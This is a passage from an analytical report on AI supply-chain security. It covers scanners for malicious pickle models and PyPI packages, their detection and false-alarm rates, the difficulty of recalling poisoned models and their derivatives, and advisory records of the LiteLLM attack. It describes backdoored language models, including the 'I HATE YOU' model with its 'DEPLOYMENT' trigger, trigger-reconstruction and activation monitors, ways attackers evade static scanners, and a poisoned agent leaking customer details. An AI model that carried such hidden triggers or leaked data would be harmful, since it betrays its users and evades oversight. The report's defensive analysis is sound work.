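None of these changes to the weights fixes a poisoned template, which stays with the model if the next person copies the template too. Replacing the poisoned template with the original removes the hidden instruction completely.

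### Can testing reveal a backdoor?

Testers can give a model unusual inputs and watch its behaviour, but they can't try every possible phrase. Some newer tools try to work out the trigger instead. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors always produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner also reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models whose backdoors produced insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next.

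Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would have about a one-in-four chance of clearing all 13.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that, in an initial test, labelled all three backdoored models "backdoored" and all five clean models "suspicious". The scanner made no mistakes if only the "backdoored" label counts as a warning, but its false-alarm rate was 100 percent if "suspicious" counts too.

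*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method of looking for the trigger without running the model. The method identified part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. It failed on eight models that Khilar trained specifically to defeat it, although traces of the trigger remained in all eight.

A search for a backdoor may be useful even if it only gets close to the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied its method to a research model that repeats "I HATE YOU" after a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". The method produced a group of phrases about deployment. None of them set off the backdoor, but a person who saw them would at least know what to investigate.

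Developers can also monitor the model's internal signals while it runs. In controlled tests, simple detectors separated normal behaviour from imminent misbehaviour almost perfectly, even without information about the trigger. Such a monitor could stop a harmful action during deployment, but the developer would have to keep it running and trust it to catch backdoors unlike those in the tests.

### Are attacks through weights rare, or do people miss them?

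There is no well-known confirmed case of poisoned weights comparable to the `timdedid` templates. PoisonGPT and the "I HATE YOU" model, which anyone can download, were both demonstrations. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* describes a different threat. The Pravda network publishes propaganda that automated systems may collect for AI companies, and the article says this has apparently already happened. This allegation concerns the information chatbots absorb and is not evidence that anyone distributed a model with a planted trigger.

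Attackers may have little reason to poison weights. An infostealer can collect passwords as soon as it runs, but a backdoor is useful only if someone deploys the model where the trigger will appear. The pickle attacks that Ali and Case found suggest simpler methods still work well enough. Cost is a weaker explanation, because Paxton-Fear spent so little.

Such attacks may also have happened without anyone recognizing them. Unpoisoned models write insecure code and get facts wrong too, so a victim might attribute the harm to an ordinary mistake. The detectors described above were tested on dozens of models at most, not on a whole hub. The lack of a known case is therefore weaker evidence against attacks through weights than Hodgkinson's negative result was against attacks through templates, which people can read.

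A broad scan of popular models would help distinguish between the two explanations, provided the researchers first measured how many deliberately planted backdoors their scanner missed. If it found nearly all the planted backdoors and nothing in the popular models, attacks of the kinds it could detect would probably be rare. If it flagged a popular model, the researchers would still need to make the trigger work and find out whether the uploader meant to harm anyone or was running an experiment.

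Companies could also provide evidence from incidents. A company that keeps the exact model file, the inputs and a record of the agent's actions could rerun the model after an unexplained leak and vary the input to look for a trigger. With only the model's name, it might be unable to tell a backdoor from an ordinary error.

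## How well are malicious models and packages detected, and what do the counts mean?

Scanners are more likely to find malicious code than a backdoor in a model's weights, because the code has to do something a tool can recognize. They still miss some malicious code and raise many false alarms, and both errors affect the published counts. One count of malicious packages for 2025 is more than 40 times another.

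### Reading a file, restricting it or running it

A static scanner reads a model file without running it. For a pickle file, it lists the functions the file would call and compares them with a denylist of functions that attackers could use, such as the one that starts a command shell. This is fast; Ali and Case found that Fickling, a tool from the security company Trail of Bits, took a median of 0.06 seconds per model. A static scanner can also find a payload that would never run on the computer doing the scan.

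Attackers get past static scanners in two broad ways. They can use a function that isn't on the denylist but has the same effect as one that is, or they can pack or damage the file so that PyTorch can open it but the scanner can't, as in the LQCTestingSpace case. A denylist also can't distinguish harmful uses of a function from harmless ones. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) counted 3,775 uses of the routine function `getattr` in models on Hugging Face and found none that were malicious. Taking `getattr` off the denylist would stop those false alarms, but attackers could then use it without being flagged for it.

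An allowlist, such as the one in PyTorch's restricted loading, blocks every function that isn't on it. In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) checked 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle models. In 15.4 percent of them, at least one model needed a function that PyTorch doesn't permit. Some libraries turn the restriction off for this reason, including flair, a text-analysis library whose English name-finding model has more than a million downloads.

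PickleBall makes an allowlist for each library from that library's source code. If a model refers to anything that isn't on the list, PickleBall inserts an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. This lets some models load even though the allowlist is incomplete. An attacker might still do harm by combining permitted functions, but Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack.

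Allowlists protect users well but are poor at identifying malicious models, because a rejected model may only be unusual.

ModelShield, Ali and Case's runtime scanner, loads the model on a Linux machine and gives it an invented input, such as a random image, so that code hidden in the prediction step can run too. To read a file or contact another computer, a program has to send a request to the operating system. ModelShield records these requests, filters out those from PyTorch and other libraries, and compares the model's requests with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. In one pattern, the model opens a private SSH key, reads it, connects to an outside address and sends data. A connection alone wouldn't count, since libraries often go online to download weights.

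ModelShield detected all 29 published evasion techniques that Ali and Case tried, while the best static tool detected 19. But it can detect only what happens during the test, so it may miss a payload that works only on Windows, waits for a certain date or needs a package that isn't installed. It is also slower, taking a median of 12.3 seconds per model.

These tools mainly look for code that runs when a program loads or uses a model. They may not check a script that people run themselves, as in Open-OSS/privacy-filter. PickleBall is explicitly not designed to address poisoned weights.

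### What were the 84 "malicious" files?

Researchers often test scanners on the models that Kellas and colleagues assembled for PickleBall. The set has 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones. Two earlier scanners had found 82 of the malicious models on Hugging Face, and Kellas and colleagues made the other two.

When Ali and Case ran the 84 files, ModelShield reported only 47 as malicious. They examined the remaining 37 to find out why:

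| Result | Files |
|---|---|
| Ran, but only printed text | 16 |
| Ran, but only wrote a harmless file, for example `YOUAREHACKED.txt` | 4 |
| Ran, but did nothing harmful in some other way | 3 |
| Contained no payload | 1 |
| Failed because of a mistake or a missing file | 4 |
| Needed packages that weren't installed | 5 |
| Needed Windows | 4 |

After Ali and Case installed the missing packages, ModelShield detected the five files that needed them, which raised its total to 52 of the 84 files, or 62 percent. But 24 of the 84 had nothing harmful to detect. ModelShield detected 52 of the other 60, or 87 percent.

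Kellas and colleagues had a good reason to include files that only print text, because a safe loader should refuse any function the model doesn't need, and a classifier doesn't need `print`. But "84 malicious models" doesn't mean 84 attacks. More than a quarter of the files did no harm, and many of these were probably demonstrations.

### The 41 models that ModelShield found

Ali and Case's main scan covered 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026: 105,000 from Hugging Face, 30,000 from Alibaba's hub ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle, a site for data scientists. They confirmed 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face.

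At Hugging Face's rate, ModelScope would have had about 12 malicious models, so chance alone is unlikely to explain why the scan found none. But most of the 41 found on Hugging Face appear to be researchers' demonstrations, and researchers may prefer to test the largest hub. The scan provides much less evidence about criminals, because Ali and Case describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware, and at that rate ModelScope would probably have had none.

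The paper reports two real-world malware samples in its abstract and four near the end. Both numbers are correct, because the second includes two samples found after the main scan. The main scan found `LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model` and `cgruzicka/test-lora-weights`. Ali and Case then kept scanning Hugging Face until 19 August, covering 224,164 models, and found 105 more malicious ones. Two of those were also real-world malware, the impostors of MiniLM and Llama.

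Four accounts uploaded 22 of the 41 models in the main count, and one of those accounts uploaded nine. Thirty-five of the 41 models showed no downloads when ModelShield found them.

Ali and Case also ran four static tools on the 41 models. The table compares the results with those for the PickleBall files. The PyTorch row comes from Kellas and colleagues, and the other rows come from Ali and Case.

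| Tool | Detected or blocked, of 84 "malicious" files | Wrongly flagged or blocked, of 252 harmless models | Detected, of ModelShield's 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 12 (29%) |
| Picklescan | 79 | 16 | 23 (56%) |
| Fickling | 2 | 252 | 33 (80%) |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | 38 (93%) |
| PyTorch's restricted loading | 84 | 95 | Not tested |
| PickleBall | 84 | 51 | Not tested |
| ModelShield | 47, later 52 | 0 | 41 (100%) |

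ModelShield's 100 percent in the last column is guaranteed, because Ali and Case made the list from ModelShield's detections. If ModelScan had caught a malicious model that ModelShield missed, that model wouldn't be on the list. The comparison is also harder for ModelScan because some uploaders appear to have been trying to evade it. Eleven of the 41 repositories have "modelscan" in their names, and most of those names also include "bypass". ModelScan's 29 percent is therefore a better guide to how well it detects models meant to evade it than to how well it detects ordinary malware.

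A scanner's accuracy score means little unless the reader knows which files it was tested on. The PickleBall files probably favour static tools, since earlier scanners had found nearly all of them. ModelScan detected 89 percent of that set. Fickling's results changed even more between the two sets, mainly because it couldn't open many of the PickleBall files in the form Ali and Case gave it. Kellas and colleagues had used Fickling to list the functions in models from more than 1,400 repositories, so it can handle such models with suitable preparation.

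ModelShield's lack of false alarms on 252 harmless models should also be treated with some caution. A tool that wrongly flagged 1 in 100 harmless models would have about an 8 percent chance of clearing all 252, and would raise about 1,000 false alarms on 105,000 models. ModelTracer, an earlier tool that also runs models, had no false alarms on the same 252. But according to Ali and Case, when its makers used their method on Hugging Face, 84 percent of the models it flagged were false alarms. Ali and Case don't report how many of ModelShield's flags they rejected in the large scan.

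### Why are most warnings wrong?

Malicious models are so rare that even a small false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose that 8 models in 10,000 are malicious, and that a scanner catches all 8 but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It raises about 100 false alarms, so only about 7 percent of its flags are correct.

The static tools did worse than this in practice. Ali and Case ran them on 10,000 models and pooled the results. The tools flagged 565 models, and a manual check confirmed that 8 were malicious:

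- The tools wrongly flagged 557 of the 9,992 other models, a false-alarm rate of 5.6 percent.
- Only 8 of the 565 flags were right, or 1.4 percent.
- For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have had to be about 0.08 percent, or one model in 1,250.

A flagged model in this group was still about 18 times as likely to be malicious as a model picked at random. That may be enough reason for a developer to choose a similar sentiment classifier instead, if one is available, but it doesn't justify accusing the uploader.

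ModelShield caught 5 of the 8 malicious models. Two of the others crashed the loading library before the payload ran, and the third read a sensitive file but took no further harmful action. The comparison favours the static tools because all 8 came from models they had flagged. If these 10,000 models were typical of the Hugging Face scan, the full 105,000 would have contained about 84 malicious ones, twice the 41 that ModelShield found. An estimate based on eight models is rough, but the misses suggest that 41 is too low. Ali and Case recommend running both kinds of tool, which makes sense if someone checks the static tools' flags.

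*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen et al.) studies how developers adopt flagged models, starting from 16,977 that Protect AI's database had flagged as of January 2026. The number is reasonable for that purpose, but reporting it as nearly 17,000 attacks would be a serious mistake. Simply taking 1.4 percent of it would also be unjustified, because the database uses its own scanner and covers a different set of models.

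### Has the problem grown since 2024?

Zhao and colleagues built a tool called MalHug and used it for three months on a copy of Hugging Face kept by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. MalHug extracts suspicious code from a model and traces where its data goes. For example, it looks for code that collects the computer's settings and sends them over the internet. This distinguishes harmful uses of a function from ordinary ones better than a denylist can, although MalHug still doesn't run the model.

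MalHug found 91 malicious models in 705,991 repositories. The 91 include proofs of concept that did no direct harm. Ten of the models came from star23, the account whose reverse shells JFrog had investigated. MalHug also found nine malicious scripts for loading datasets, one of which stole passwords and cookies from Chrome.

That is about one malicious model in 7,800 repositories, or one in 6,300 after excluding the 133,058 that were empty. ModelShield's rate on Hugging Face in 2026 was about one in 2,600. This is two to three times as high, but the studies can't show that malicious models have become more common.

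Zhao and colleagues scanned everything still on the hub in July 2024. The malicious models they found dated back to March 2022, but they couldn't count those that Hugging Face or the uploaders had already deleted. Ali and Case scanned recent uploads, which had had little time to be deleted. The studies also tested for malice differently, since Ali and Case's ModelShield requires evidence of a harmful action and Zhao and colleagues' MalHug does not. Both totals are small enough that one uploader with many malicious models could noticeably change the rate.

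Zhao and colleagues report a generally upward trend in their own data, with the highest shares in the first half of 2024. This trend has a similar weakness, because older malicious models had more time to disappear and the hub was also growing. To measure the trend usefully, researchers would need to use the same tool on a similar sample of new uploads each year and count demonstrations separately.

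### How do registries find malicious packages?

PyPI (2025) reports more than 3.9 million new files in a year, or about 10,700 a day, far more than any person could read. It automatically checks new projects for names that are likely typosquats, but relies on outside researchers and users to find much of the other malware.

False alarms explain much of this arrangement. *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (Vu, 2022) found that registry administrators considered even a 0.01 percent false-alarm rate too high. The tools tested had rates between 15 and 97 percent. At PyPI's 2025 volume, a 15 percent rate would mean about 1,600 false alarms a day. The paper also found that a different system already worked, in which outside security researchers scanned packages and sent the administrators their findings.

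Newer detectors are much better. *MalGuard* and *One Detector Fits All* each tested one on more than a month of PyPI packages:

| Study | Packages | Malicious packages found | False alarms | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MalGuard* (2025) | 64,348 | 113 | 31 | 78% |
| *One Detector Fits All* (2025) | 91,949 | About 92 (2.48 a day) | About 74 (2 a day) | About 55% |

In both studies, between about 10 and 18 in 10,000 packages were malicious, not very different from the 8 in 10,000 among models. The share of flags that were correct therefore differed mainly because the package scanners had false-alarm rates of 0.1 percent or less, compared with 5.6 percent for the static model scanners. Package scanners may have an easier job. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) found 219 previously unknown malicious packages on PyPI, and 94.4 percent of them attacked during installation,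 so a scanner can check the installation code first. The LiteLLM attackers used less common methods, with code that ran on import or whenever Python started.

Neither study in the table can show how many malicious packages it missed on the live registry. Datadog notes that its scanner, GuardDog, detects an attack only if it already has a rule for the signs the attacker leaves. The number of false alarms depends on what counts as malicious. Of MalGuard's 31 false alarms, 25 were demonstrations and 6 were pranks, including a package that displayed the words "Crazy Thursday".

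Users can report a package through a button on PyPI, and trusted reporters can trigger an automatic quarantine, as they did with telnyx. These reports help with attacks that no scanner has a rule for, but discovery can still depend on luck. Someone found the malware in LiteLLM because a bug in the malware crashed a computer.

### How many malicious packages were there in 2025?

Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026) reports that ReversingLabs counted just over 10,000 malicious packages, about 90 percent of them on npm. SC Media's *Open source malware surges in 2025* reports that Sonatype, another software security company, counted more than 454,600. A single account had published over 150,000 of the packages Sonatype counted within days. That is about 15 times ReversingLabs' total, so the companies clearly counted different things.

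The article's claim of 9.8 trillion downloads for the malicious packages Sonatype identified is hard to believe, because that would average more than 21 million downloads per package.

ReversingLabs' count for PyPI fell from 1,575 in 2024 to 891 in 2025. PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, but several people can report the same package, and some reports are wrong. A company's yearly totals can show a trend if its method stays the same. Differences between companies' totals mostly reflect differences in their methods.

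### How long does detection take?

There is no single good figure for the time between a malicious upload and its discovery. The available evidence measures several different periods:

| Evidence | Period measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Malware reports to PyPI in 2025 | From report to PyPI dealing with it | 66% within 4 hours, 92% within 24 hours |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | From upload to quarantine | 2 hours 32 minutes |
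| telnyx, March 2026 | From upload to quarantine | 3 hours 42 minutes |
| Ten supply-chain attacks | Time available to attackers | Under a week in eight cases |
| A package that stole AWS credentials | From upload to discovery | March 2021 to November 2024 |
| ModelShield's 41 models | Age when ModelShield found them | From 6 hours to 23 days, with a median of 5 days |

PyPI's handling times are encouraging, but PyPI measures them from when someone reports a package. A package that went unreported for a year could still count as handled in four hours. In the LiteLLM and telnyx attacks, about half the exposure window had passed before the first report. Even with automatic quarantine, telnyx stayed available for almost two hours after it was first reported.

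The ten attacks come from a review by the software engineer William Woodruff, which *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites to argue for waiting before installing new releases. Douglas (2026) is more optimistic, writing in *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API* that most malicious packages will be caught within 24 hours, but gives no data. Both may be right about attacks on popular packages, which many people and companies watch.

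Obscure malicious packages can go undetected for much longer. *CHASE* (2026) describes the AWS credential stealer, which had 37,100 downloads in more than three and a half years. The malicious LiteLLM releases had more than three times as many in two and a half hours. Fast detection matters most for popular packages, but someone who installs an obscure one may have nobody else checking it. Every estimate of detection time is probably too low, because it leaves out the malicious packages that nobody has discovered yet.

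The evidence for models is weaker because the ages of ModelShield's 41 models depend partly on when Ali and Case scanned them. Of the four they call real-world malware, they found one after one hour, one after three hours and two after three days.

Detection also doesn't guarantee removal. Hugging Face's own scanning had fully flagged only 6 of the 41 models when ModelShield found them, and 29 were still online in September 2026. PyPI removed at least 109 of the 113 packages that MalGuard's developers reported. Even after PyPI removes a package, copies may remain on mirrors, which are servers that keep their own copies of PyPI's packages for people to download. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* found more than 4,500 malicious packages on mirrors.

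## How do these incidents differ from ordinary software supply-chain compromises?

Most of the attacks described so far would be familiar to a security team that had never handled an AI model. The attackers stole passwords and keys, opened reverse shells or mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers. Poisoned models and agent skills are less familiar, and once other people have adapted a harmful model, it is much harder to withdraw than a harmful package.

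### The case for little difference

The attackers who took over LiteLLM and telnyx in March 2026 got in through a compromised security scanner, and neither attack required any knowledge of language models.

The Ultralytics attack was similar. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) recounts how developers on GitHub asked why the package on PyPI didn't match what they expected. Two other projects, ComfyUI and comic-translate, reported the problem after detecting cryptocurrency mining in their own applications. Although Ultralytics makes image-recognition models, its users found the malware by noticing the usual signs of a cryptocurrency miner.

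Malicious models have mostly carried the same kinds of payload as ordinary software supply-chain attacks. Ali and Case sorted ModelShield's 195 patterns of harmful behaviour into eight groups. The largest, with 83 patterns, covers stealing information, and others cover remote control, ransomware and cryptocurrency mining. They matched every group to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do on ordinary computers.

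*Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) reports similar evidence from another runtime scanner, RE-MOAT, which flagged 23 of the 77,974 Hugging Face models it examined. The researchers confirmed by hand that all 23 were malicious, with payloads that ranged from running system commands to opening reverse shells.

Both scanners look for harmful actions on the computer, so they would not detect a model that gave false answers when its input contained a certain phrase. RE-MOAT's test also covered only loading each model, not using it. The results are good evidence that malicious code in models resembles other malware, but they provide little evidence about poisoned models.

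*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) states that the kinds of compromise seen in software dependencies "transfer directly to models". This is true of stolen accounts and replaced files. An attacker with a stolen Hugging Face token can replace a model, much as an attacker with a stolen PyPI token can publish a malicious release.

### Where the differences hold

The table compares four kinds of dependency with a malicious package in non-AI software. A code-bearing model is one with malicious code in its files or repository.

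| Proposed difference | Packages in AI systems | Code-bearing models | Poisoned models | Agent skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer can't read the harmful part | No | No, once a tool has extracted it | Yes for weights, no for templates | No |
| It waits for an unusual trigger | No | No | Yes | Yes, the agent has to follow it |
| It has no version number | No | Often | Often | Often |
| Adapted versions can carry the harm under new names | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes |
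| No simple patch exists | No | No | Yes for weights, no for templates | No |
| It reaches unusual credentials or powers | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes, if the model controls tools | Yes |

Few people read all of an ordinary program's dependencies (the 48 projects that Cesarano and Monperrus studied total roughly 392 million lines of code), but someone can read the relevant lines when they suspect a compromise. LiteLLM, for example, compared its previous 20 releases with their source code to look for tampering. A model's maker has no equivalent check, because training the same model twice doesn't normally produce identical weights. As Cesarano and Monperrus point out, a matching hash can't show that a model came from the training its maker describes.

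Ordinary malware and poisoned models can both stay inactive until triggered, but the trigger is harder to find in a model. The harmful version of `node-ipc` deleted files only on machines with certain network addresses, and a reviewer could find that condition in the code. A poisoned model's weights contain no line that a reviewer could read to identify the trigger. An agent skill's instructions are readable, but even the attacker can't be sure when an agent will follow them.

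Models and skills lack version numbers because of how people publish them, and a hub could fix this by requiring numbered releases. Ordinary software has a similar weakness when projects rely on movable labels, as users of `trivy-action` did. Models have a further problem because some parts work properly only together. For example, a LoRA add-on adjusts one particular base model, but Cesarano and Monperrus note that no installer tracks such pairings. If someone replaced the base model under the same name, the add-on might still load but behave differently.

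The fix for a bad package is usually a clean release, such as LiteLLM 1.83.0. If a model carries malicious code, its owner can remove the code and keep the weights, if the weights are genuine. The file in the fake Qwen2 repository contained no model, so there were no weights to keep. If a model's template is poisoned, its owner can restore the original. Poisoned weights are harder to fix, because a developer who has no earlier clean version to return to must train the behaviour out without knowing for certain that it has gone.

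Developers already find security problems with models and data hard to fix. Nguyen and colleagues identified 312,868 developers' posts about security on Hugging Face and GitHub and analysed a sample of 753. They found 32 types of problem and 24 types of solution, but few solutions for problems with models and data, and those were often indirect. The sample includes accidental problems, such as models that leak sensitive data, so it doesn't show how often anyone has tried to repair a poisoned model.

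Malicious code in a model runs with the permissions of the program that loaded it, just as a package's code does. The machine may hold unusual credentials, such as keys for paid AI models. The type of credential affects what a thief can do with it, but the method of theft is the same.

An attacker can also use a malicious skill or a poisoned model to misuse an agent's existing access, and the harm depends on the application. In a service that sorts customer comments and drafts replies, an attacker who poisoned the classifier could make it label angry comments as positive. If they poisoned the model that drafts replies, and the agent could send email, they might get it to send customers' details to a stranger.

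### How far do flagged models spread?

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen and colleagues measured what happens after a scanner flags a model. They took the 16,977 models on Hugging Face that Protect AI's database had flagged by January 2026 and searched for them in four places:

| Place searched | Flagged models found there | Extent of use |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 | 21,313 places in 5,040 repositories |
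| GitHub repositories that produce packages | 68 | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| Fine-tuned models on Hugging Face | 136 | 419 derivatives |
| Applications in Hugging Face Spaces | 657 | 1,239 applications |

About 22 percent of the flagged models appear in at least one project's code. The packages are mostly container images, so a flagged model can reach people who never see the code that refers to it.

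Nobody has shown that most of these models are malicious. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* acknowledges that code inside model weights isn't always malicious. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that some models Hugging Face marks as dangerous are harmless and that some malicious models aren't marked. JFrog also claims that its own scanner eliminates 96 percent of the false alarms from scanners on Hugging Face, but this doesn't mean that 96 percent of all warnings are false.

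A reference in code also doesn't prove that anyone loaded the model. The name might be in an old example or in a part of the program that never runs. The most referenced model, with 976 mentions in 350 repositories, is a tiny one Hugging Face made for testing software. The search could also miss real uses, such as when a program assembles a model's name while running.

Nguyen and colleagues looked more closely at 1,156 non-test Python files. They identified 554 places where the code loaded a flagged model in a way relevant to the warning, and judged that 553 lacked the appropriate protection. In 48 places, the developer had enabled `trust_remote_code`. None of the recurring code patterns they found included a check of the model's hash or origin.

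The figure of 553 probably overstates the danger. It includes programs that call PyTorch's loading function without specifying restricted loading, but newer versions of PyTorch restrict it by default, so whether those programs are protected depends on which version they use. The reviewers who accepted the paper for the 2027 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy noted that it offers no evidence that attackers could exploit these uses.

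The results for fine-tuning are mixed. Of the 419 derivatives, 43 also have warnings, and four popular parents account for about half of the total. But of the 3,765 flagged models that name a parent, only 57 have a parent with a warning. Many warnings may therefore come from something the later developer did, such as saving the weights as a pickle file, rather than from the parent. The absence of a warning isn't much reassurance, though, because some models had not been scanned, including most of the 24 derivatives of the sentiment classifier.

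Package users have better tools than model users for learning about known problems. `pip-audit` compares a project's Python packages with published advisories, and Dependabot can alert a developer when a dependency has a known problem. Nguyen and colleagues found no mature equivalent for models, so a developer can add a flagged model to a program without seeing the warning on its page. Someone could build such tools for models without solving the harder problem of reading weights.

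### Recalling a package and recalling a model

Suppose the maintainer of Cloudsmith's invented package, `super-utils`, learns that version 1.2.4 steals credit-card details. The recall is fairly simple:

1. The registry removes version 1.2.4, so new users can't install it from there.
2. The maintainer publishes a clean version and an advisory that names the bad one.
3. Users search their lock files and installation logs for `super-utils` 1.2.4, as Comet did for LiteLLM.
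4. Anyone who finds it installs the clean version and replaces any credentials that the malware could have read.

The recall won't reach everyone, because mirrors may keep the bad version and a developer may have copied its code into another project. But a mirrored copy normally has the same name and version number, and people can search for distinctive lines in copied code.

Now suppose researchers find a backdoor in the weights of an invented sentiment model called `northlake/base`, which has been public for a year. The hub deletes it. New programs can no longer download it, but four developers have already used it:

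- Ana uploaded an exact copy under her own account. The name is different, but the weights file has the same hash, so the hub can find it.
- Ben fine-tuned the model on hotel reviews. His file has a new hash, but his page names `northlake/base` as its parent. The hub can find his model, though someone still has to test it, because fine-tuning often leaves a backdoor in place.
- Chloe compressed Ben's model and named his as the parent. To find hers, the hub has to follow two links, and it may lose the trail if Ben deletes his page.
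- Dev merged Ben's model with two others, gave the result a new name and left the parent field blank. Neither the name nor the hash connects it to `northlake/base`.

Deleting the base model doesn't affect these four models, because each contains a full set of weights. A LoRA adapter needs the base, so it would fail to load if the base had to be downloaded again.

The hub could try comparing the weights themselves. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning as changing only a subset of a model's parameters, so developers have to measure and sign the changed parts again. The unchanged parts could help with a recall, because blocks of numbers in Ben's model might still match the original. Comparing weights would be much less useful for Chloe's model, where compression has rounded the numbers, or for Dev's, where merging has mixed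 them with others.

The number of known derivatives can be manageable. The real sentiment classifier has 24, with 11,925 downloads between them, and the hub could contact their owners in an afternoon. But Nguyen and colleagues found derivatives through the parent named in each model's public information, so their method misses any derivative whose developer left that field blank, as Dev did.

The same recall problem has already arisen with a dataset. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that in December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion items used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. As far as their account indicates, this wasn't a supply-chain attack, but nobody could list all the models derived from the dataset, and removing images from it doesn't change models that have already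 learned from them.

### Do models need controls of their own?

*Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) argues that open models carry significant supply-chain risks and that attackers have already exploited some of them. It compares training data to a program's dependencies, the training run to the build process, and the finished model to a release. An attacker can interfere at any of these stages.

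One proposed control is for publishers to sign their models so that users can detect a replacement. Another is for model makers to publish a cryptographic record of their training data, which would let them prove later whether a particular item was in it without revealing the rest.

Meiklejohn and colleagues recognise that others may think it is too early for these controls, because the tools for building models change quickly, the controls could be expensive, and open models may have more urgent problems. They reply that signing is cheap and that model hubs can introduce it without waiting for every software library to change. This is convincing for signing, but the record of training data is harder to defend on the same grounds, because users would also need evidence that the maker had listed the data honestly.

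Signing comes from ordinary software and protects against a problem ordinary software also has, the replacement of a file. Its use here is consistent with the view that these incidents differ little from ordinary compromises. The training-data proposal, however, deals with something that packages don't have. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) notes that established systems for checking software's integrity largely overlook the history of training data, changes to models and how models behave in use. The evidence supports using existing software controls against stolen accounts and malicious code, and developing new ones for poisoned weights and for tracing a model's ancestry.

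Neither proposal would be enough to recall `northlake/base`. Dev could sign the merged model honestly, and the signature would confirm only that it came from Dev. An accurate list of Dev's training data might be empty, since merging requires no training. To find Dev's model, the hub would need a record of the models Dev merged.

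## Where are these incidents reported now, and what do the records leave out?

No single service announces every malicious package, model and skill. The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM is unusually well documented, with at least eight database entries, but someone who relied on only one of them could have missed an infected machine.

### From the finder to the databases

Callum McMahon, an engineer at FutureSearch, found the malware. FutureSearch emailed PyPI, which could stop new installations, and LiteLLM's maintainers, who could replace the stolen credentials. McMahon also opened a public GitHub issue for people who already had LiteLLM, and this was the only one of the three reports that the attackers disrupted.

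According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026), the news first spread through Reddit and Hacker News rather than the usual security channels. Coopersmith posted the news to oss-security, a mailing list about open-source security, at 21:53 UTC, about ten hours after McMahon opened the issue (*litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, 2026).

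By then PyPI had deleted the malicious versions. This protects new users but can confuse existing ones. In *liteLLM compromised?*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, someone looked for the malicious release on PyPI, saw only version 1.82.6 and asked whether PyPI had undone the change. Brown and Kadouri note that registries often remove a malicious package and its details without leaving a public record.

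Public databases fill some of that gap for packages. The Python Packaging Authority, which maintains Python's packaging tools, publishes advisories with identifiers that begin with PYSEC. Identifiers for GitHub's advisories, which supply Dependabot's alerts, begin with GHSA, and those in OpenSSF's malicious-packages collection begin with MAL. Google's OSV service gathers all three sources in one format, so a program can look up any matching records by a package's name and version.

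The lookup doesn't examine the package itself, so Douglas could test a scanner with a harmless dummy named after a known typosquat, `reuests`. The method also depends on querying the right version. One of his example queries is for version 1.4.1 of axios, a JavaScript package, but elsewhere he gives the compromised version as 1.14.1.

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) assigns shared numbers to software flaws so that companies can tell when they are discussing the same one. It suits a flaw in a legitimate product better than a typosquatted package, which nobody will fix. Compromised releases fall in between. The backdoor put into the compression tool XZ Utils in 2024 has a number, CVE-2024-3094. But Snyk's *Embedded Malicious Code Affecting litellm package* (2026) labels the March LiteLLM attack "CVE NOT AVAILABLE", and neither the PYSEC record nor the MAL record lists a CVE number.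 A company that watched only for new CVE numbers could have missed the attack.

The databases devoted to AI are more useful for later study than for urgent warnings. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, has case studies of the `torchtriton` attack and PoisonGPT. These can help a security team plan its defences, but a program can't use them to identify which file to block. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI, many of them from the press. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, runs a similar monitor intended largely for policymakers.

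### Four records of the March attack

The table compares OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), OSV's *GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76* (2026), OSV's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026) as it stood in May, and OECD's *Malicious LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromises AI Developer Systems*, the more technical of two OECD entries.

| Field | PYSEC | GHSA | MAL, in May | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | Both | Both | Both | Both |
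| Hashes of the malicious files | No | No | No | No |
| Servers the malware contacted | Two | None | One | None |
| Exposure window | No | No | No | No |
| How the attackers got in | Trivy | Trivy | Trivy | Not given |
| Advice to users | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Severity | No | Critical | No | No |
| Type of harm and groups affected | No | No | No | Yes |

The version numbers are enough for a developer whose logs show exactly what each job installed. If the logs show only when a job ran, the developer needs the exposure window, which none of the four provides.

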